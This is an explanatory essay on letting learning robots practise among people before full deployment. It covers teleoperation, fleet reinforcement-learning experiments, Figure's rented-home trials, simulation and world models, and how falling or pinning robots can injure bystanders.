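# Letting robots learn and work in the real world before they are ready for deployment: safety, ethics and practice

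## What does it mean to release a robot that is still learning?

A learning robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, acts on them physically, and changes its behaviour in response to data, including data from its own work. Most industrial robots do not learn. An engineer programs an arm to weld one joint, and it welds that joint until somebody reprograms it. Developers of learning robots want machines that can cope with kitchens, warehouses and pavements that no engineer has described in advance, and the most direct way to develop them is to let them practise in such places. People who live and work there therefore meet the robots while they still make mistakes.

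The mathematician Alan Turing described this difficulty in "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory. He suggested that one way to build a thinking machine would be to copy a whole person in machinery, with cameras, microphones, wheels, mechanical hands and an electronic brain. The machine should be free to "roam the countryside" to find things out for itself, but Turing thought the danger to ordinary citizens "would be serious". The machine would also be enormous, and although he considered this approach probably the surest route to a thinking machine, he judged it too slow and impracticable.

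Turing proposed to start with a brain that had little or no body, and looked for subjects it could practise on: games such as chess, the learning and translation of languages, cryptography and mathematics. Most of these appealed to him because they need little contact with the outside world. He doubted whether a machine without a body could learn languages, which seemed to him to depend on senses and movement. A wrong move in chess injures nobody, and a program can play many games overnight. A robot that has to pick up plates cannot avoid contact with the outside world, because that contact is what it must learn to handle.

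### Learning to clear a table

Suppose a company is building a wheeled robot with two arms and wants it to clear a kitchen table after a meal. The robot has to put the plates in the sink, the leftovers in the fridge, and the crumbs in the bin.

A robot's policy is the program that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. Many times a second, the policy receives camera images and joint positions and outputs a small movement. This can be written as a = π_θ(o, g), where a is the next action, o is the sensor readings, g is the instruction, and θ is the policy's adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Learning means changing θ, so a robot updated on Wednesday may move differently on Friday than it did on Monday, even with the same table, plate and instruction. A safety test done on Monday is therefore only indirect evidence about the robot's safety on Friday.

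In many of the leading systems, the policy is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "clear the table" and outputs robot movements. Developers build these models on networks already trained on images and text, according to a 2026 review of robot capabilities by the research organisation Epoch AI. Some companies start instead from video-generation models or very large simulations. To get the best performance on harder tasks, developers still fine-tune the model on data from the particular task.

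Much of that data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. The operator wears a headset, sees through the robot's cameras and moves its arms with handheld controllers, while the system records everything. The work is slow. At a training centre in southern China described in Reuters' *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026), a novice trainer may need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, and an experienced one 50. Teleoperation can also make a robot look far more capable than its policy is, so a visitor who watches a robot clear a table learns little about its abilities without knowing whether a person was controlling it. When Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event in 2024, human operators were almost certainly controlling them, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers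 any time soon* (2026).

An intervention happens when a person corrects or takes over from a robot that was acting by itself. For example, if the robot squeezes a wine glass too hard, a supervisor might hit the stop button or a remote operator might loosen the grip. The intervention keeps the glass from breaking and marks a mistake that can be used to train the next version of the policy.

A bystander is a person near the robot who neither bought it nor chose to work with it, such as a toddler, a dinner guest or a plumber. Bystanders have not agreed to anything, unlike the owner, who accepted the terms of sale, and the company's test staff, who accepted a job.

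### Laboratory trial, release and deployment

In a laboratory trial, the developer controls the room and who enters it. The table-clearing robot works in a mock kitchen with plastic plates, and only employees are present. Release means letting a robot that is still learning operate outside the laboratory, under limits and supervision. The company might choose ten homes, forbid knives and glass, keep the arms slow and have an employee watch each session. Deployment means putting the robot into ordinary use, where people rely on it without the developer's close supervision. A family might leave for work and expect a clean table in the evening.

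Moving from release to deployment changes who relies on a robot and who watches it, but the robot does not have to stop learning. It can receive updates for years while in ordinary use. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* notes that Tesla collects data from its cars to train the next generation of its self-driving software. A workable test for deployment is whether the work would still be done to an acceptable standard if the developer withdrew its supervisors and remote operators tomorrow. If it would not, the robot is still in release, even if it is described as deployed in the contract.

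Commercial practice makes this test awkward to apply, above all when a company sells an unfinished product that is supposed to improve in the buyer's home. The robot maker 1X prices its household humanoid, Neo, at $20,000, or $500 a month. Epoch AI looked at a demonstration in which Neo watered plants, and judged that the robot did not appear to be acting autonomously. Imagine that a family buys a machine at this stage of development to clear its table, that the maker's remote staff handle whatever the policy cannot, and that the recordings go into training. The family relies on the robot, as in deployment. The robot makes a beginner's mistakes, as in release. But nobody has selected the home for its suitability, and no trained supervisor stands in the kitchen, unless the maker has arranged for it. (A trial in which a company cleans homes to gather data raises the same problem in a plainer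 form.)

Outside the home, businesses also have robots learn while they work. Unstaffed Chinese pharmacies have become important "data training grounds" for humanoids, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), so customers who buy medicine there also help train the robots, perhaps without knowing it. In *China's humanoid robots have captivated the world* (Liu and He, 2026), the head of a Chinese rental company says that renting out robots brings them into real-world scenarios as well as earning money.

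The word "deployment" is a poor guide to whether a robot has been released. Robotics papers often use it for any operation of a policy in the real world, even an afternoon in a borrowed kitchen. Epoch AI is much stricter about "production deployment", which it reserves for commercial use with proven economic value. Its "pilot deployment" covers operation within a limited area or scope, and much of that would count as release. Companies use "deployment" even more loosely.

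### How many robots, and how many at work

Humanoids get most of the public attention and most of the effort to count robots. They are an imperfect proxy for learning robots, since many humanoids only perform rehearsed dances, and many learning robots are arms bolted to a floor or carts on wheels. Humanoids are also a small share of all robots. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that factories use around 5 million industrial robots, most of them single-purpose.

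Estimates of how many humanoid robots were sold or shipped in 2025 vary widely. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted about 7,000 sales for industrial and professional use (Reuters, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*). The research firm Omdia put shipments at about 13,000 (Werner, *Omdia*), while IDC, another research firm, estimated 18,000 (RoboticsTomorrow, *AGIBOT Tops IDC Robot Ranking in Five Major Application Scenarios*, 2026). Bank of America's analysts estimated about 20,000. The figures differ partly because definitions do. The Federation leaves out consumer and military robots, and requires that a humanoid operate autonomously in an environment designed for people, though it need not have legs.

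Humanoid robot shipments clearly grew in 2026, whatever the baseline. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 in the first half of the year alone, while TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100. The two sources disagree more seriously about what the robots are for. Counterpoint Research assigns over 60% to entertainment, data production and research, about 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70%. The two can hardly both be right unless TechNode's figure counts robots hired out for shows or bought to produce data as commercial, which seems the most likely explanation. Based on Counterpoint Research's shares, roughly 4,000 of the humanoids shipped in those six months went to factories and warehouses.

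A humanoid robot delivered to a factory can still be some way from doing useful work there. Alex Zhou, founder of the Chinese robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that only the low thousands were really working, according to iDNES.cz's *Roboti už běhají, zvládnou i kung-fu. O budoucnosti ale rozhodnou jejich ruce*. Zhou has a commercial interest in saying that today's robots lack good hands. But Susanne Bieller, secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics, also told Reuters that many humanoids sold in 2025 did no productive work, because the buyers were research institutions or companies that use them to generate training data. She added that carmakers were running pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots.

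### What Agility's filings show

Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, is the best-documented case. It makes Digit, a humanoid that mostly carries totes, the plastic crates used in warehouses. In November 2026 it became the first American-listed company to make only humanoids, and listing required it to disclose its finances. Its September filing showed net sales of $1.8 million for 2025 against an operating loss of $140 million, according to Crowe (2026) in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*. About 64% of that revenue came from related parties, and more than half reportedly came from five robots that one of Agility's investors bought, according to da Costa in *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street*. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) puts revenue for the first half of 2026 at $174,362, with no robot sales, and DonanımHaber's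 *İlk kez bir insansı robot şirketi halka arz oldu* gives a rounded version of the same figure.

The filings also show how loosely "deployed" can be used. According to Crowe, Agility has deployed Digit at nine customer sites. Nexithon Technologies, which looked at later documents, describes nine *committed* facilities, with very small numbers of robots at each customer. Agility's own slides from October list three robots at the Georgia warehouse of its flagship customer, the logistics company GXO. The slides list eight for the car-parts maker Schaeffler, which has itself spoken of three.

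Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at the Georgia site since June 2024, and GXO will take the robot into two more warehouses from early 2027, as Agility Robotics (2026) announced in October. A repeat order from a large customer is some evidence that the robot is useful. Still, 100,000 totes over that period is only about 115 a day for the whole site, unless the true total is much higher. Agility reports over 65,000 operating hours across all customers, which is about what 32 full-time employees would work in a year. GXO's chief executive has said that its humanoids have not yet earned a return. The $300 million of orders that Agility advertises come from a single customer, which is a related party, and depend on a new model meeting its specifications.

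Agility trains its robots on data from customers' sites, according to DonanımHaber, so Digit is a learning robot in the full sense. The share of tasks that need a person's help would be the most useful figure for deciding whether Digit is in release or in deployment at GXO, but Nexithon Technologies observes that no company publishes it. Agility reports accuracy of about 98% "while on-task", which excludes anything that happened while the robot was off task.

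### Which tasks run commercially

Epoch AI's review is more useful than a count of robots for judging what robots can do. It grades 14 tasks by the best robot available for each, whatever its shape, and excludes machines that follow a script or are remotely operated.

| Stage | Industrial | Household | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals | |
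| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects | Cleaning a kitchen; watering plants; taking out the trash | |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages on a conveyor | Folding laundry; tidying a bedroom | |
| Pilot deployment | | | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied items | | Working underwater |

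All three navigation tasks have reached at least paying or public use. Only one of the eleven object-handling tasks has, and it runs in warehouses that the operator can arrange around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows items, works in a zone without people and calls for human help when it meets something it cannot handle. No household task on the list has reached even the pilot stage, though some simpler, related tasks have. Robots from the company DYNA folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, but towels are among the most uniform household objects.

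No robot can yet do the whole job of cleaning a kitchen, which includes clearing the table. A robot from the company Figure loads and unloads a dishwasher but cannot handle forks and knives. Robots from Physical Intelligence have carried dirty dishes to the sink and wiped surfaces, and the company says they did some of this in homes that were not in the training data. Neither company has tested its robots on everyday variations, such as dried food on a plate or a nearly full dishwasher.

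### Who gains from the practice, and who bears the risk

Epoch AI concludes that transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places, separates useful robots from demonstrations. This is the best argument for release. If a robot never leaves a mock kitchen, its developer will not find out how it handles dried-on food, a cat on a chair or a child who reaches for the same cup. Any failures would then appear after deployment, with nobody supervising. On this view, a careful period of release makes robots more useful and also safer for everyone who encounters them later.

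A robot that is still learning after its release makes mistakes near people. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time, and makes 10,000 movements a day, makes 100 mistakes a day. Suppose a home robot handles twelve objects on the table at each meal, and handles each one correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. It will make at least one mistake at about one meal in nine, or roughly every third day in a home with three meals a day. Most of these mistakes will be spilt drinks, but a few could involve a knife, or the robot's heavy arm and a small child.

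So far, keeping people at a distance has contained much of this risk. In 2025 the roboticist Rodney Brooks advised people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot, which is easy enough to arrange in a warehouse. That separation is starting to disappear. *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* describes Agility's next model as its first that can work close to people without physical barriers, and a household robot cannot keep its distance at all. Each hour of practice improves the developer's policy and gives later customers a better robot, but a dinner guest within reach of the arm is exposed to the risk without benefiting from that evening's practice.

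## How do robots learn from real work, and could they learn it elsewhere?

It is more reasonable to expose a dinner guest to a learning robot if the robot learns a lot from the evening and could not have learned the same things in a simulator, in a rented flat or from videos of people clearing tables.

### From recordings to a first policy

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers adjust a large network until it predicts recorded data well, without moving a robot. The recordings include images and text from the web, the movements of many kinds of robot and, increasingly, video of people doing chores. After pretraining, the table-clearing robot's policy may recognise a plate and reach roughly towards it, but it cannot yet clear a table.

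Next, the robot learns by imitation. Teleoperators clear the table repeatedly, and the developer changes θ to bring the policy's output in each recorded situation closer to what the operator did. Roboticists call this supervised fine-tuning. It takes a lot of recording. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 337 hours of demonstrations for eight tasks, including more than 100 hours for brewing tea.

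Imitation alone often fails on long tasks. Skilled operators rarely make a beginner's mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. If a policy puts a plate down slightly off-centre, the table no longer matches any in the recordings, so the next movement is worse and takes the robot even further from the situations it was trained on. Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning from Fleet Experience* that a policy trained only on demonstrations folded a T-shirt in 65% of attempts. Another, trained the same way to pack a phone and its accessories into a box, a task of two to three minutes, succeeded in 2 of 120 attempts.

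### Supervised work and corrections

The robot now works by itself while a supervisor watches, and it makes movements that nobody has checked beforehand. If the arm swings towards a glass, the supervisor can stop it only after the swing has started.

In a method called HG-DAgger (human-gated dataset aggregation), the supervisor decides when to take over, and the developer retrains the policy on the corrections. The corrections are useful because they start from the robot's own mistakes, which ordinary demonstrations miss. In the data Yu and colleagues collected this way, a person was in control 40% to 75% of the time, depending on the task. The researchers used only one-second stretches that a person controlled throughout, and dropped the start of each takeover, when operators tend to hesitate or jerk the arm.

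### Scoring and reinforcement learning

Someone then has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. In both fleet experiments described below, people gave most of the feedback as a yes or no at the end of an attempt. Each attempt involves thousands of small movements, so the learning method must work out which of them affected the result.

Reinforcement learning usually does this with a critic, a second network that estimates how good a movement is. In the system that Wang and colleagues built, an attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise, so the critic's estimate Q(s, a) is roughly the chance of eventual success if the robot makes movement a in situation s. Here a is a block of 30 small movements lasting one second. Training pulls Q(s, a) towards the target

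y = r + γ^H · Quant_τ(V(s′)),

where r is the reward earned during the block, s′ is the situation after it, H is the number of movements in the block and γ is a discount just below 1. V(s′) is the spread of the critic's estimates for the movements on record in situations like s′, and Quant_τ picks a value from that spread. A high τ picks an optimistic value, and the system lowers τ when the estimates are widely scattered. Through repeated updates, the credit for a finished cup of tea passes backwards, one block at a time, to the moment when the robot picked up the tea leaves.

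The developer then shifts the policy towards movements that the critic rates highly:

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / λ).

π_ref is the policy learned by imitation, and λ controls how far the new policy may depart from it. A movement that the imitating policy would almost never make therefore stays unlikely, even if the critic rates it well. This keeps the robot fairly close to what people have shown it, but it does not make any single movement safe. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety, so limits on a robot's experiments have to come from somewhere else.

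Reinforcement learning adds a new source of unchecked movements. A robot trained to imitate operators makes unplanned movements when it copies them badly. With reinforcement learning, the developer changes the robot's goal from copying operators to earning a reward, so the robot also starts to favour movements that no operator demonstrated.

### When the policy changes

These systems use fleet learning, in which a central computer pools the experience of all the robots, trains a new version of the policy and sends it back to them. Wang and colleagues released a new version every 50 training steps, and each robot loaded the latest one between attempts. Data from a finished attempt typically took 41 seconds to reach the central computer, and a new version typically took 38 seconds to reach a robot. A tea-making robot could therefore start each attempt with a slightly different policy.

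Yu and colleagues instead ran the policy on cloud servers and attached a version number to each block of movements. This design could let the policy change partway through an attempt. Neither group describes a test that a new version had to pass before the robots used it. Going without such a test is tolerable when staff watch every robot, but in a home the family would be present when each new version was first tried.

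### Physical Intelligence's version

Physical Intelligence published an influential version of this cycle in its November 2025 paper on a model called π*0.6, and presented it at a robotics conference in July 2026. The method, RECAP, collects a robot's successes and failures, along with human corrections, and trains a network to predict how far the robot is from finishing its task. It labels a movement "good" if it brings the robot closer to finishing than expected, and labels all human corrections "good" too. The policy learns from both good and bad movements, and the developer then runs it with the label set to "good".

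The company reports that on some of its hardest tasks RECAP more than doubled tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Its robots folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso. RECAP trains in rounds, so the policy stays fixed during each period of work. In April 2026 largely the same researchers published a quicker method, RL Token. It leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small additional policy to refine its movements while a single robot practises. The fleet experiments use both methods as baselines, in versions that the rival teams adapted themselves.

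### Sixteen robots and eight tasks

Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, trained one policy on 16 of the company's two-armed G1 robots. Four robots restocked groceries on shelves, in a freezer and in an open cooler, and moved misplaced items. The other 12 worked in groups of three, brewing tea, making juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes. These jobs were longer, taking three to five minutes each.

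The robots started with 652 hours of recorded experience. About a third of it was failures, including sessions in which operators deliberately explored what could go wrong. The robots then practiced for four hours, or about 60 hours in total across all of them, and people stepped in when needed.

The average score across the eight tasks was 0.76 for imitation alone and 0.85 for both HG-DAgger and RECAP. Reinforcement learning on the existing recordings raised it to 0.88, and the four hours of practice then raised it to 0.95. More than half of the improvement over imitation therefore came before the new practice began, although the recordings included 128 hours of earlier attempts by robots. The new practice helped most on the long tasks, where it raised the score from 0.79 to 0.91. The grocery tasks had little room to improve and went from 0.97 to 0.99.

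The paper's average success rate of 95% is easy to misread because the definition of success varied by task. For groceries, the score is the share of attempts that succeeded. For the long tasks, evaluators gave each step 1 point, half a point or none, and averaged the points. If a robot completes each step of a six-step job 91% of the time, independently of the others, it will finish the whole job in only 57% of attempts. The true completion rate could well be higher, since steps that succeeded imperfectly or on a second try also earned half a point, but a score of 0.91 for making tea does not mean that nine out of ten attempts were perfect. Wang and colleagues do not report how often people intervened during practice, which makes it hard to judge how independent the robots were.

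### Ninety-six robots packing phones

Yu and colleagues at Tsinghua University, AgiBot and the computing company Infinigence AI wanted to remove the need for human corrections. They first trained a separate policy for each of five tasks, using demonstrations and corrections. The robots then learned only from their own attempts, in runs of about seven to eight hours. Operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure, put the objects back and watched for danger, but did not show the robots what to do.

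The method needs no critic. When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end. It searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for the ten stretches that look most similar, and the policy then imitates those stretches more often. Each block i of successful movements has a weight w_i, which the system updates as

w_i ← ρ·w_i + (the share of block i that falls inside the retrieved stretches),

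with ρ = 0.88 so that old failures gradually lose influence. The chance that training uses block i is w_i divided by the sum of all the weights. The failures decide what the policy practises, but it never copies a failed movement.

The team tested each policy in 120 attempts on two robots of the same model that had not supplied training data. The success rates were:

| Task | Robots in training | Demonstrations only | After human corrections | After learning from own attempts | People operating the robot |
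|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting flowers in a vase | 16 | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Plugging in a charger and moving a phone | 16 | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Screwing a stool together | 32 | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone box | 96 | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

The last column is a low bar because it describes six people controlling a robot remotely rather than using their own hands. One of them packed 5 of 20 phones, and two others packed 19. The policies also did better than RL Token and RECAP, which averaged about 85% and 86%, but the comparison was uneven. RL Token had one robot and 30 to 100 attempts per task, and RECAP had at most 559 new attempts on any task, whereas the 96-robot run produced 9,834.

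Larger fleets generally learned better, with phone packing rising from 86.7% with 16 robots to 98.3% with 96. Each robot practised for the same length of time, so a larger fleet also had more data. We cannot tell from this experiment whether 96 robots working for a day learn more than 16 robots working for six days.

The experiment also shows that practice can make a robot worse. When the policy learned from its own attempts on two robots, success at the charging task fell from 60% to 40%. With eight robots, success at phone packing fell from 79% to 71%. Learning from human corrections on a single robot cut success at stool assembly from 63% to under 2%. Yu and colleagues suspect that the policy had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. A household robot that learned only from its own kitchen might have the same problem.

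The robots also needed people in order to learn. The 96-robot run stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch, because someone had to reset the objects and mark the result. At least one robot had a fault every 22 minutes on average, usually a computer or network problem, though these faults took up only 1.3% of the robots' time. All the training robots worked at one site. The paper's "deployment" is closer to a very large laboratory trial than to release in the sense used here.

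### Figure's thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure tested how well a robot running its Helix 2.5 model could do household work in places where it had never practised. The company first trained the model on Index, its collection of videos of people's everyday activities. According to Леви, in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*, more than 86,000 people a week contribute through a phone app and wearable cameras, and the collection grows by about 35 minutes of video every second. That is roughly four hours a week per contributor. Figure then trained the robot on three tasks, using data collected elsewhere, and took it to 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

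Figure ran the tests itself, and its chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented the homes. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results have not been independently peer reviewed. However, the scoring rules, which Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes, were fairly strict. The robot had to put 13 to 15 toys into a basket, with at most a minute per toy. It had three minutes to fold each towel so that the four corners lay within about an inch of one another. For the bed, it had to place the pillows and both upper corners of the duvet properly and leave the cover smooth. Partial success earned no credit, and an attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety. Figure used one version of the policy for each task and did not adjust it between homes.

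The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. An otherwise identical policy without the Index pretraining completed 9%, or 8.3% by Леви's account. That policy started from random numbers. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, had started from a network already trained on images and text, as 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* points out. The comparison therefore shows that training on videos of people is much better than no pretraining, but not how much those videos add to the pretraining that other companies already use.

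The 56% success rate is also a poor measure of safety, because a crookedly folded towel and an arm that a supervisor had to stop both count as failures. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* judges the rate too low for dependable household work and reports that Figure itself does not consider general humanoid robotics solved.

### Practising in simulation

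A simulator calculates how a robot and the objects around it would move. A simulated robot can fall over thousands of times an hour without hurting anyone, and the developer can run many copies at once. Walking and balance skills learned in simulation transfer to real robots fairly well. Figure used only simulation to train the part of Helix 02 that controls whole-body movement. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* states that this part replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code.

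Simulation never matches reality exactly. Developers narrow the gap by randomly varying friction, weight and delays during training, so that the real robot's values fall within the range the policy has already handled. This works best when engineers know what to vary. It is harder to simulate a damp cloth, sauce that has dried onto a plate or a plug that catches on the rim of a socket, because small errors in the calculated contact can change the result.

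Simulation is useful for rare events, because a developer can simulate a child running in front of the robot a million times. But the developer has to think of the event first, and the simulated child will behave only as it was programmed or trained to. Real people may tease a robot, try to help it or grow careless around it after a month without incidents.

### Practising in a learned world model

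A learned world model is a network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after a given movement. The policy can practise on these predictions instead of on real objects. Because the network learns from recordings, it can reproduce much of how soft objects such as towels look when they move, without anyone having to write equations for their motion.

However, a realistic image can still get the physics wrong. Video does not directly record force, so a model may predict that a cup stays intact in a grip that would crush it. The model also has few recordings of rare events to learn from. Reinforcement learning tends to exploit the model's errors, so a policy might learn a grasp that works only in the predicted world. World models therefore seem best suited to comparing policies and rehearsing common situations, with real trials to catch the errors. They are also weak at predicting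 people's reactions, because the recordings so far include few families living with robots.

### Mock homes and borrowed homes

A mock home contains real plates, towels and friction, so skills that depend on contact and soft objects transfer much better. But it lacks variety, so a robot that has practiced enough in one mock kitchen may excel there and still do poorly in another kitchen.

Physical Intelligence measured the value of variety by leaving out parts of the training data for an earlier model, π0.5. With all the data, the robot followed instructions correctly 94% of the time in tests that went beyond its training examples. Without the recordings from stationary robots in many other homes, the rate fell to 33%. Simply having less data may explain some of the drop, but removing other large sources of data hurt performance less.

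This is good evidence for collecting data in many homes, but much weaker evidence for release. A company can rent homes, as Figure did, or bring a robot to a consenting household for a day of demonstrations with an operator in control. Staff can stage some interruptions, such as a person reaching across the table, but they know they are part of a test. A developer should not use toddlers as test subjects to make the scene more realistic.

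### Learning from recordings of people

Recordings of people are much cheaper than robot practice and expose nobody to a moving robot arm. A robot can learn from them what objects look like, where people put them and the order in which people do things. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that its robot learned to find its way through cluttered rooms from human video alone.

Human video and robot data also seem to complement each other. In other experiments, Physical Intelligence found that human video helped more when the robot's pretraining was more varied. When the task was sorting eggs by colour, using more than about 60% of the robot data helped only if the researchers also used human video in the final training.

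Video does not record how hard a person squeezes. Gloves with sensors can record finger positions and some pressure, but a robot's hand has different joints, skin and strength, so the robot cannot simply copy the readings. Serious accidents are also rare in these recordings. The people in them are reacting to other people, so the recordings are little help in predicting how they would react to a robot.

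### Brooks's doubts about dexterity

Rodney Brooks argued in a 2025 essay that humanoids will not become dexterous through the methods that companies were then promoting, mainly because dexterity depends on touch. The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people with numb fingertips become strikingly clumsy even though they can still see what they are doing. Brooks pointed out that speech and image recognition succeeded by learning from the right kind of signal. Companies that film people's hands miss most of the sensations that make dexterity possible, and he doubted that more video would make up for this.

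Developers have responded partly by improving the hardware. Figure says that with touch sensors and palm cameras, Helix 02 can pick out single pills and push measured doses from a syringe. These are the company's own demonstrations.

The robots that Yu and colleagues trained had simple grippers, three cameras and joint sensors, and their policies received no touch readings. The robots still completed the charging task, which includes pushing a plug into a socket, in 97.5% of attempts. Real contact shaped what they learned even without touch readings, because a badly aligned plug did not go in and the attempt counted as a failure.

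This result is evidence against any claim that precise work requires a humanlike sense of touch. It does not refute Brooks, who was criticising attempts to learn general dexterity largely by watching people. Performing one practised task with known objects is very different from finding a key in a pocket. His argument is most convincing when applied to learning from video alone, which makes real practice more important.

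### Is release necessary?

Wang and colleagues argue, as developers often do, that no fixed set of recordings can cover everything a robot will meet, so robots have to keep learning where they work. Their results support part of this argument. Practice on real objects improved their policy beyond what it had learned from recordings, especially on long tasks. But neither fleet experiment needed customers, children or passers-by, so the results show that robots benefit from real practice, not that they must practise among the public.

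Robots can also do real work away from bystanders. Before testing Helix 2.5, Figure ran a ten-month pilot at BMW's plant in South Carolina, where its robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours. BMW's account of the pilot mentions additional safety barriers, according to Market Business News.

Releasing a robot becomes more valuable when its remaining mistakes depend on conditions that a developer cannot stage. Suppose a failure happens once in 10,000 hours of household work. The 96 robots in the phone-packing run worked a combined 660 hours or so in a day, so a fleet working at that rate would see the failure about once every 15 days, provided it can happen in the developer's building. If the failure requires a sleepy parent, a dog and a broken cup, the fleet may never see it. People's long-term habits around robots are also difficult to study without letting some people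 live with one.

Companies also have a financial reason to release robots early, though this does not make early release necessary for learning. A developer that trains robots in its own buildings pays for the rooms, the objects and the staff who put everything back. If it sells a half-trained robot instead, the customer provides the home and pays for the robot.

The case for releasing a robot is therefore strongest once it has largely stopped improving in halls and borrowed homes and its developer can name what it still needs to learn from ordinary life. Figure's robot has not reached that point. It fails at 44% of its attempts to make beds, fold towels and collect toys, and the company could probably fix many of those failures in rented homes before the robot has to work around a family.

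## How can a robot hurt people, and what limits the injury?

A robot's danger depends on the mass and speed of its moving parts, how hard its motors keep pushing after contact, and which part of a person's body it touches. Even a policy that rarely fails can kill someone if it controls a heavy, fast robot, whereas frequent failures may be harmless on a light, slow one.

### Blows, trapped hands and hot loads

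Suppose the table-clearing robot swings its arm into a guest's shoulder. The contact lasts a fraction of a second, the guest moves away, and the harm depends mainly on the arm's speed and effective mass. Gearing can make the effective mass much larger than the arm's weight suggests. If a motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint, its rotor is 100², or 10,000, times harder to stop at the joint.

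If the arm instead pins the guest's hand against the table, the hand cannot move away and the motors can keep pushing, so even a slow movement can break bones. Stopping the robot does not always help, because the brakes may hold the arm in place with the hand still pinned.

The load a robot carries can be more dangerous than the robot itself. Agility's new Digit 5 can repeatedly lift 50 pounds (about 23 kg), according to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). A load of that weight lands with about 220 joules of energy after falling one metre. A robot can also cause a severe burn without any collision by tilting a pan of hot oil, and a sensor that measures contact forces would register nothing unusual.

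The battery adds a risk of fire. Damage to a lithium-ion cell can start a reaction that heats the cell further and spreads to neighbouring cells, and pressing the robot's stop button does not end the reaction. A fall can cause such damage, and a household robot may charge overnight while the family sleeps. Tangermann mentions fires, injuries and, in extreme cases, deaths among the harms robots can cause in warehouses.

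### When stopping makes a robot fall

When a machine goes wrong, the usual remedy is an emergency stop. On a factory arm, pressing the button cuts power to the motors, and brakes lock the joints. Bolts hold the base to the floor, so the arm stays where it is.

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) calls this "actively controlled stability" in its draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. The term covers any robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including some four-legged and wheeled robots. Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, told Mint that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you".

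A simplified calculation shows how little time there is. Treat the robot as a single mass at height h on top of a rigid leg, with no motor correcting its balance. If it leans by a small angle θ, gravity makes the lean grow according to

θ″ = (g/h)·θ, so θ(t) = θ₀·cosh(t/T), where T = √(h/g).

Here θ₀ is the lean when the power goes off and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². If h is 0.8 m, T is about 0.29 seconds, and a lean of 2° grows to 20° in about 0.85 seconds. A real robot may fall sooner because its knees fold, or later if friction in the joints slows it.

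Designers of two-legged robots therefore have to make the robot reach a stable posture, such as a squat, before the power goes off, whereas on a factory arm the two steps happen together. But squatting needs working motors, sensors and balance software for another second or two, and one of these may have caused the emergency. If a supervisor sees the robot's arm swinging towards a child at its feet, cutting the power may stop the arm but drop the robot on the child, while keeping the power on means relying on the software that has just swung the arm.

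### How much energy a fall releases

*Calculation.* A falling robot releases energy E = m·g·h, where m is its mass and h is now the distance its centre of mass drops. For a drop of 0.8 m:

- an 80 kg robot releases 80 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 630 joules;
- a 30 kg robot releases 30 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 235 joules.

The comparison understates the difference between the two robots, because a 30 kg humanoid is usually shorter as well as lighter. If the smaller robot's centre of mass drops only 0.5 m, the fall releases about 147 joules. Brooks similarly argues that doubling every dimension of a robot makes it eight times as heavy, so it needs at least eight times the energy to move in the same way. In a fall, the centre of mass also drops twice as far, so gravity supplies 16 times the energy. People who have stood comfortably beside a half-size humanoid have therefore learned little about how dangerous the full-size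 version is.

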